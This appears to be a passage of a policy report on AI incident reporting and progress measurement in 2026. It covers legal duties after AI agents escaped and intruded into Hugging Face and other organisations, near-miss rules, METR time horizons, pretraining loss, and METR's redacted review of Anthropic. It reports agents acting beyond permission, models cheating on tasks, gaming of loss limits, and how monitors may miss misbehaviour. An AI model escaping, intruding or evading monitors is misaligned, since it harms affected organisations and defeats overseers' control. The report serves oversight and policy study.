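Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no power here because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer places it on the market (Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). An internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release mainly drove the Hugging Face attack, and an internal research model carried out one of Anthropic's three intrusions. On this reading, the companies were doing work that legislators wanted to exempt.

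The Commission could answer that the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and that the agents were acting on real systems. The companies could reply that they never meant to test anything on those systems, and that real-world testing under the Act means deliberate trials outside the laboratory. A better argument for the Commission is that not all the models were prototypes. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, shortly before the agents compromised Hugging Face, and Sol agents took part. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brings the whole incident under the reporting duty, including the prototype's role, because the prototype was mainly responsible and a report that left it out would hardly contain the "relevant information" the Act requires. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to carry out adversarial testing, so it would be odd if it exempted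 everything that went wrong during such a test.

These arguments seem strong enough to support investigating the Hugging Face case. They would be much weaker if an escape involved only models that a company never sells, and developers' most capable models are often internal.

### Whether voluntary disclosure was enough

After the summer's escapes, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI called voluntary reports insufficient, and the late discoveries support his view. If Reuters had not investigated, the public might still not know about the German website. Arnold and Llerena add that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. When a developer has disclosed no escapes, outsiders cannot tell whether it had none, failed to look or kept quiet.

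OpenAI also limited the scope of the outside investigation. Mission Local reported that METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group that worked with METR, agreed to examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. That period excluded the warning signs in May. The two groups also agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had responded.

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their main incidents without a clear duty to do so, and faster than the 15 days SB 53 would have allowed. OpenAI disclosed two days after its security alert, and Anthropic six days after identifying its incidents. Anthropic looked for its own incidents only because it had read about OpenAI's, so a confidential report to the state would not have prompted that search.

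Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence for voluntary reporting than OpenAI's. Hugging Face had already announced its breach and was investigating it when OpenAI came forward, so OpenAI might have been found out anyway. Two of the organisations Anthropic's models entered were unaware of the intrusion, and Anthropic could probably have kept the matter secret. But Anthropic disclosed just after OpenAI had done the same and received some credit, and companies may behave differently when they would be the first to admit a new kind of failure.

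Opponents of wider reporting duties worry that they would produce too many reports. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns in *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database* that overly broad requirements could burden developers, produce information of little value and give plaintiffs material for lawsuits. California's emergency office told Mission Local that the law does not aim to capture every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Singer and colleagues say California still has to decide how to sort incident reports by importance.

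How serious this problem is depends on which events the law requires companies to report. If it had required a report whenever a model entered an outside organisation's systems without permission, the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed would have produced three reports. If it had covered every attempt by a model to get round a restriction, and a hypothetical 1% of runs contained such an attempt, they would have produced about 1,400. The true figure could be higher, since METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks.

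### Reporting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, through luck or because a safeguard worked. SB 53 requires reports of near misses only if they meet the conditions of its deception category. Governor Newsom has since ordered state agencies to recommend a new definition that covers losses of control like the Hugging Face break-in, and LawAI has published detailed proposals.

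LawAI would first replace the conditions about harm with events that a company can observe. Developers would report thefts of unreleased model weights, cases in which a model circumvents its developer's controls, autonomous cyberattacks, and damage to critical infrastructure, even if nobody was hurt. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents would qualify as autonomous cyberattacks, and nobody would have to decide whether a model had been deceptive or whether catastrophic risk had risen. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training, so the 10^26 threshold would no longer matter for incident reporting.

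Developers would also have to report near misses and anything else they judged important to public safety. In late May 2026, for example, an OpenAI team saw agents getting online without permission. With a 15-day deadline, a report would have reached the state by mid-June, about four weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. Officials could then have asked what OpenAI was doing about the problem, and its managers would have had to find out.

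That outcome assumes that the team would have recognised what it was looking at, but OpenAI's account suggests that the company did not yet understand the wider implications. A near-miss duty also gives a company a reason not to search its records, because it can't report what it hasn't found. LawAI therefore wants developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. A report is also of little use if the agency only files it. SB 53 does not let officials share incident reports with other developers that might have the same weakness, and it gives the emergency office no power of its own to demand records or order an investigation. LawAI would change both provisions.

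Another approach is to make reporting compulsory only for serious incidents. A proposal in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would require companies to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and would invite them to report near misses. Aviation has long combined mandatory and voluntary reporting, but it also protects people who report their own mistakes. An invitation alone would give American AI developers no comparable protection. Reporting the Hugging Face break-in would probably have remained voluntary under the proposal.

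Requiring companies to report every actual intrusion or escape, but only summarise near misses periodically, would keep the number of reports manageable. Arnold and Llerena suggest something similar. They would allow more time to report events that need no emergency response, and let companies combine and anonymise some reports so that finding a problem doesn't automatically bring punishment. Officials would learn about a pattern like the one in May somewhat later than under a 15-day rule, and how much later would depend on the interval between summaries. A quarterly summary due at the end of June could have described the pattern before the break-in, but one due at the end of July would have come too late.

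## Companies' published measures of AI progress in 2026

During 2026, frontier developers began to publish figures on how fast their models were improving and how much of the research AI was doing. No law required them to. The preferred measures changed within months, so they are a good test of how long a detailed reporting requirement would have stayed useful.

### Time horizons

At the start of 2026, the best-known measure of progress was one that the evaluator METR had introduced in March 2025. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR researcher David Rein explains the method in the podcast episode AXRP's *47* (2026), which uses the example of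 Claude Opus 4.5. That model had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This is how long a person would need, and the model may finish much sooner.

The measure works only if the set includes tasks that models often fail. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks in the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. METR added longer tasks in an update called Time Horizon 1.1 and also found faster progress. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the update, METR had previously estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, but those of recent models doubled about every three and a half months. At the faster rate, horizons would grow from Opus 4.5's level in November 2025 to more than eight hours in about eleven weeks and more than 50 hours within a year.

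Once a model solves nearly every task in METR's set, its success rate stays above 50% even on the longest ones, so METR has to guess the task length at which it would fall to 50%. Longer tasks are slow to produce because somebody has to do each one to find out how long it takes. One attempt at a 100-hour task takes a professional two and a half working weeks. In April, Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. By November, METR itself was reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were "getting harder to measure".

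The horizon estimates were never very precise. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated them to allow for errors in the human times, some of which METR had to estimate because nobody had completed the task. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so Opus 4.5's could be anywhere from about two to eleven hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a doubling doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes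 to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A legislature could reasonably use the trend as a warning sign, but a legal limit of, say, 40 hours would be hard to defend.

### Anthropic's three measures

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic proposed measuring how companies produce models as well as what the finished models can do. A few days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a coordinated slowdown of frontier development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much AI research Claude does, how the company oversees AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic wanted the public to learn as much as possible of what developers know.

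The table gives the main values and what outsiders would need in order to check them, as summarised by 박정환 (2026) in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a post on a Korean developers' forum.

| Measure | Value | What outsiders would need |
|---|---|---|
| Research that Claude leads | 26% of AI research and development in August 2026 | A common method, and a check on the model that did the grading |
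| Oversight of agents | Monitors covered 100% of agents' actions in August and blocked 0.002% | The share of known misbehaviour that the monitors catch, and independent attacks on the system |
| Computing power for safety | 6% of the total for AI research and development, July 13–20 | Definitions of the categories, and a repeat of the sorting on a random sample |

The first measure uses the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's research at this level rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. In August, Claude was at least collaborating with people on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

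To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal records, Slack messages and other documents, then grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. This covered far more work than a staff survey could, but it meant that Anthropic's own product assessed how much Anthropic relied on it. The measured share of work led by AI also depends on how a company divides that work into tasks. If a researcher chooses an experiment and Claude writes and runs the code, Claude has led one of two tasks, or two of three if writing and running the code are counted separately.

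The oversight figures need similar care, because a monitor that approved every action it inspected could still have 100% coverage. Anthropic's real-time system examined more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checking after the event, and people read roughly the 50 most urgent. The real-time system's low block rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed things. For anyone to tell which, Anthropic would need to plant known examples of misbehaviour and report how many the monitors found.

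Anthropic warned that the 6% figure for safety understates the effort, since safety research often needs much less computing power than training a frontier model. The figure also covers only one week, so a large training run could change it substantially. Anthropic noted that computing power is still among the easier inputs to verify, because chips leave records of what they ran. The company said it would give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors, and that the evaluators would monitor these measures.

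SB 53 requires no specific information about how a company uses its internal models, so the September figures covered one of the law's largest gaps. They also provided information similar to what Charnock and colleagues wanted from companies about human review and the use of computing power.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company's internal capability index rose at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

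In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, gave a different impression. He called recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true. AI might do much of the work behind each new model without making the index rise any faster, if progress would otherwise have slowed as research got harder. Things may also have changed since the October figures, because the company released several models that autumn. Outsiders can't tell whether either explanation is right, because the interview came with no updated index or code figures.

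Google DeepMind based its 88% on code changes, while Anthropic based its 26% on research tasks, many of which aren't code. Each company also drew its own line between steering and supervising, so the figures don't show that AI leads about twice as much work at Anthropic as at Google. AP (2026) reported that METR estimated in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but this doesn't contradict Google's account of its own progress.

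### Pretraining loss

Later in November, OpenAI published pretraining loss, a measure that companies had almost always kept private. It shows how well a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, and lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". If the probability is 50%, the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, or about 0.69. At 10% the loss is about 2.3, and at 100% it is zero. The tester repeats this for every token and averages the results to get the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity.

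An average loss of 0.9 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 41%, as a geometric average, which a few very bad guesses can lower a lot. Small differences in loss can matter a lot, because a model that already predicts the easy words can only improve by predicting the hard ones better, such as those in a line of code that requires understanding everything before it.

Researchers like loss because it can keep falling after models have solved every task in a set. No model predicts unseen text perfectly, so there is always some room to improve, though nobody knows exactly how much. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

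### OpenAI's figures and the break in February 2026

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of text from the company's own code. He wanted developers to agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and to cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He admitted that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), but judged that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this.

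GPT-5.2, from late 2025, predicted the test code only slightly better than GPT-4 had in 2023, but the loss then began to fall sharply. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two connected straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability models assigned to the correct token had been growing by about 2% a year, and was now growing by 17%. The calculation excludes an unreleased OpenAI model.

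The figure of seven is uncertain. METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Some of the flat stretch could also be an artefact of OpenAI changing its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this change. If a passage has a total loss of 90 over 100 tokens, the average loss per token is 0.9. A tokenizer that cuts the same passage into 90 longer tokens would give an average of 1.0 for a model that predicts the passage equally well. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its test set is small.

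Even if the break is real, it needn't mean that AI has started to speed up AI research. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, ordinary human progress accumulated and then appeared all at once. METR's fitted line falls by an average of roughly 0.05 a year over the four years, which is about twice the earlier pace but less than a third of the recent one, so the backlog could account for much of the change. If the loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate through 2027, the backlog will be a much weaker explanation.

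METR found no such break at that time in two other measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and its own METR Capability Index. Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on December 5, in a note they described as less reviewed than METR's usual reports. Besides loss, models differ in how well they use extra output, such as a long chain of reasoning before an answer. OpenAI could have improved this ability through 2024 and 2025 while its models' loss hardly changed, then improved the loss in 2026. The indices would have risen steadily throughout. An official who received only loss figures would have seen little progress for three years and then an alarming jump, while one who received only index scores would have noticed nothing unusual in 2026.

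### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered Pachocki on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called OpenAI's data a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's loss curve in return. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat.

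Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Loss's main omission is reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) give the comparisons Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
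|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their losses were almost the same. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by ten points, so a lower loss still helped. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's capabilities, not an upper one.

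These models all date from 2024 and the first months of 2025, when companies had just begun to use reinforcement learning on a large scale and OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. They show that models can improve greatly with little change in loss, but they are weaker evidence about a year like 2026, when OpenAI's loss was falling quickly again.

The second drawback is that companies can manipulate the number by changing the training mix or the format of the test. A company under a loss limit would have an unusual incentive to make its model look worse at prediction than it is. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, perhaps starting from smaller pretrained models. Kaplan thinks this could be the riskier kind of training. A model rewarded for results may learn to cheat whenever cheating scores well, whereas predicting text gives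 it fewer opportunities to cheat.

In September, Anthropic listed the share of research led by AI, the oversight of agents and the division of computing power as measures of progress. Eleven weeks later, Kaplan, its chief science officer, favoured combining a capability index with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The lists serve somewhat different purposes, since the September measures were meant to inform the public and Kaplan's would help set limits. Even so, a law that had copied the September list would have lacked two of Kaplan's three measures.

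### How a company could game a loss limit

Two days before Kaplan's reply, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down, published *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). The analysis assessed a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which companies would not train models to a lower loss for at least a few months, and concluded that this would be good but not as good as other ways of slowing down.

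Larsen and colleagues' simplest example of gaming is a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but it would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its average loss would be infinite, and it would pass any limit based on loss. An auditor would spot this trick at once, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones. They think auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

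Auditors could also face honest disagreements about what counts as gaming. A company might have good technical reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at a time or to fill in gaps in a text. Its next-token loss might then be higher than that of an equally capable model trained in the usual way.

Larsen and colleagues are more worried that, under a loss limit, researchers could keep finding better training methods without applying them to a large model. If someone then stole the methods, or the limit ended, capabilities could jump most of the way back to the old trend. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods too. They also partly anticipated Kaplan on reinforcement learning, since they find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for later training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher.

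They still support the limit because it would gain time, and because companies and auditors could improve a standard once it existed. Their support depends on their belief that AI should slow down now, so they are fairly relaxed about exactly where the limit falls. Someone who doubts that AI should slow down now would worry more about a limit that stops the wrong models.

Most of these objections are weaker against a rule that only requires companies to report loss. A company gains little from making its best model look like a bad predictor if nothing happens when the figure improves. Once a regulator attaches consequences to the figure, companies have a reason to manipulate it, and those that suspect a limit is coming might start earlier.

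### What a reporting law written in early 2025 would have missed

If a legislature had passed a law in spring 2025 listing the measures of progress companies must report, it would probably have started with tests for dangerous abilities, which the industry itself recommended. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published that April, describes how to test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Testers ask novices to carry out a harmless simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare the two groups' success rates. Legislators might have added training compute, scores on popular benchmarks and the time horizon, a measure METR had just introduced.

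The tests for dangerous abilities would have remained useful in 2026, because it still matters whether a model helps novices make weapons. But they are little help in predicting how soon the next model will arrive or how much of it AI will build. A time horizon measured on the original tasks would have stopped distinguishing the best models from one another in early 2026, and the benchmark scores would have been no more useful.

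Anthropic's automation index would almost certainly not have been on the list. Claude led less than 1% of the company's research even in February 2026, and would have led almost none a year earlier. Legislators might have asked companies to describe their internal use of AI in general terms, as SB 53 does, but not to report how many agents were running at once or what share of their actions a monitor checked. By August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once on its most-used internal platform alone.

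In spring 2025, experts would probably have advised against requiring companies to report pretraining loss. OpenAI's figure had hardly moved since GPT-4, and reinforcement learning was producing the most visible gains. GPT-4.5 had just shown that a company could lower its loss substantially and still be overtaken by a model with a higher loss. But if the legislature had required quarterly figures anyway, officials would have seen several flat readings and then a clear change from spring 2026. OpenAI published its figures in November, about nine months after the break in METR's fit, though it must have seen its own results much earlier.

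A law from 2025 would have missed most of what researchers found worth reporting in 2026, but companies that published voluntarily were also late to report the measure that changed most. Requiring companies to report the main figures their own leaders used to track progress, whatever those were, could perhaps have avoided both problems. OpenAI would then have found it hard to leave out its loss. But each company decides which figures its leaders use, and a lawyer might suggest that they stop tracking an unfavorable figure, or at least stop recording it.

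### Who chooses the units and the timing

Because no law specified these measures, each company reported its own version. OpenAI tested its models on code from its own codebase, while Anthropic used different data and units. Kaplan says readers can therefore compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, so the published figures don't show which company's models predict text better. The automation figures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind have the same problem.

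Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could quite easily build one dataset for testing every company's models. The dataset would have to stay secret, since a company that trained on it would get an artificially low loss. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove most of the problem caused by differences between tokenizers. A government could arrange this without asking companies to reveal how they train their models, although each company would have to run the test on its unreleased models and let somebody check that it had tested the right model.

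The timing of publication is harder to fix. Anthropic published its measures days after its chief executive called for a slowdown, and OpenAI published its loss history to support a proposal of its own. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but a company that releases data to support an argument has a reason to choose data that fit, and might not have published figures that contradicted it. Anthropic's 6% figure for safety research covers a single week that the company picked.

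OpenAI's post prompted Anthropic to publish its own figures within about two weeks, much faster than any legislature could have acted. Mowshowitz had also publicly called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs. But companies can stop publishing just as quickly. Between 2024 and 2025, several developers stopped disclosing information they had previously made public, and a loss curve is more useful to rivals than most of that information.

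A legislature could require any company that starts publishing a regular measure of AI progress to continue it or explain why it stopped. This would make it harder to drop a measure when the results become embarrassing, but it would also give company lawyers a good reason to advise against publishing one in the first place.

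## An outside assessment with redactions: METR at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, Anthropic let the evaluator METR examine internal records that bear on how fast Anthropic's models are improving. METR wanted to estimate how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. No law required Anthropic to grant this access, which METR called unprecedented. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

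### The terms of access

METR's staff on the project were equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They also saw forecasts of a future model's performance. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

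Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the limits on METR's access. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models. It relied on Anthropic's records of their scores, so it could more easily catch a mistake in Anthropic's reasoning than one in the data. But the records included facts that outsiders almost never see, such as the day each model became available to most employees, so METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

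Anthropic's control over METR's text varied by project. METR (2026) disclosed the terms of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed the terms of a shorter review. The table compares both sets of terms with those of the November assessment.

| METR's work | Main evidence | Anthropic's rights over the text |
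|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 evaluation, September 1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten business days of access to the model | Could review and edit METR's draft; METR approved the final wording |
| Misalignment review, October 20 | The internal version of Anthropic's risk report | Could veto publication and redact anything; redacted nothing |
| Acceleration assessment, November 5 | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had, and whether the findings depended on it |

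METR's right to disclose redactions is the most important change. If evaluators cannot say that a company has redacted their report, readers will assume that the published evidence is all there was.

Two weeks before the assessment ended, Anthropic announced a broader arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, while Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publication of its risk analysis. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It wanted evaluators to see this information and share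 their evidence and conclusions.

### How much faster Anthropic was moving

Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old rate. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade, which excludes much of what researchers do. AP described the baseline as "a year ago", but METR used the pace over about 19 months.

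The unredacted evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

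The estimate fell to 1.4 with models from all developers included. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. The unreleased models make this harder to believe, and he says they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. SB 53 would not have revealed these data points, because it does not require public reports on internal models.

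METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed that this figure was subjective and very uncertain. On a simple reading, if Anthropic's pace had doubled, then without AI it would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but thought other factors besides AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another reported trying far more ideas because AI saved a day or two of work on each.

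In informal Slack polls, the average estimate among staff was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how the two figures could be consistent. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted text. In her model, progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. For the total to double from two to four while compute grows as before, methods must contribute three. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power doesn't grow any faster, tripling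 the rate of discovery requires nine times as much effective labour, because the square root of nine is three. Cotra's range is four to nine times, and she raises it to roughly ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research speeds up.

The calculation is useful as a plausibility check, but different assumptions would give quite different answers. METR saw records that might have confirmed or ruled out some of those assumptions, while the public has only a rough model.

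### What the August risk report left out

Anthropic had published its own *Risk Report* (2026) three months earlier, in August, covering misalignment, automated research and other dangers. The report disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that appeared to be stronger than Mythos, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) noted. It also raised the estimated risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited the company with revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

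On research speed, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which Anthropic let METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR used the private figures to calculate a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

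METR's criticism is fair. A reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably imagine 1.3 or 1.5, and would not guess that the company considered a true figure above two plausible. The public text did warn readers, since SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic as "less confident in this assessment" than before. The sentence would probably be hard to challenge as false or misleading under SB 53, because 1.97 is below two, Anthropic had admitted some doubt, and the Act protects reasonable statements made in good faith. However, the August report seems to have fallen short of the standard Anthropic proposed in June, that the public and private versions should lead readers to similar conclusions.

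The number two mattered because Anthropic had made it a threshold. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy sets an early warning for AI research automation. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, the threshold has two parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

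Anthropic held in August that it had not reached the threshold. METR partly disagreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic later moved closer to METR's view. In the registration statement for its share offering, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in December it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. Cotra thinks it has already crossed the threshold. However, METR measured acceleration against the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. Anthropic's relatively slow stretch before late 2025 would make the acceleration look too large, while the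 fact that AI was already giving some help in 2025 would make it look too small.

Estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, so nobody can tell from the index alone whether Anthropic has reached two. This gives the company considerable freedom to decide when to announce that it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic was franker about how close the threshold was in the investor document than in the August report, which is consistent with the stronger legal penalties for omissions from a prospectus. The investor document was also more than two months newer, so the company may have known more by then.

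Outside reviewers have influenced these reports before. METR (2026) reviewed the same section of the February edition, then issued an updated review describing changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. Both reviews came with an appendix explaining how the two differ.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic said its redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it found some redactions difficult even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

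Readers can partly infer what was removed from the gaps in the argument. Mowshowitz notes that METR reported no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic removed the analysis behind this. Cotra says METR's reasons for attributing most of the recent speed to AI are also missing. These are probably the two most important questions for forecasting, since they bear on whether the acceleration will reinforce itself. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Cotra wanted to avoid this when she argued that investigators should publish their evidence.

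Anthropic's reason is plausible. If most recent progress has come from better methods, as its chief science officer has argued, a rival could learn where to look from a chart showing which stage of training improved and when. The redactions would do less to prevent the reaction in Ding's model, where a rival speeds up because it learns that it may be behind. Any competitor can learn that from METR's headline, which Anthropic allowed it to publish.

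Companies also change their minds about what is too sensitive. Anthropic gave METR various pretraining metrics, and on December 4 it published its pretraining loss curve in response to OpenAI. Outsiders can't tell whether the curve was among the material Anthropic had removed a month earlier. If it was, either the competitive harm was not very great or Anthropic decided that joining the debate was worth the harm.

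The full text might not settle the matter. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. Other experts might interpret the evidence differently, but they can't do so while it is redacted.

### The request from the House of Commons

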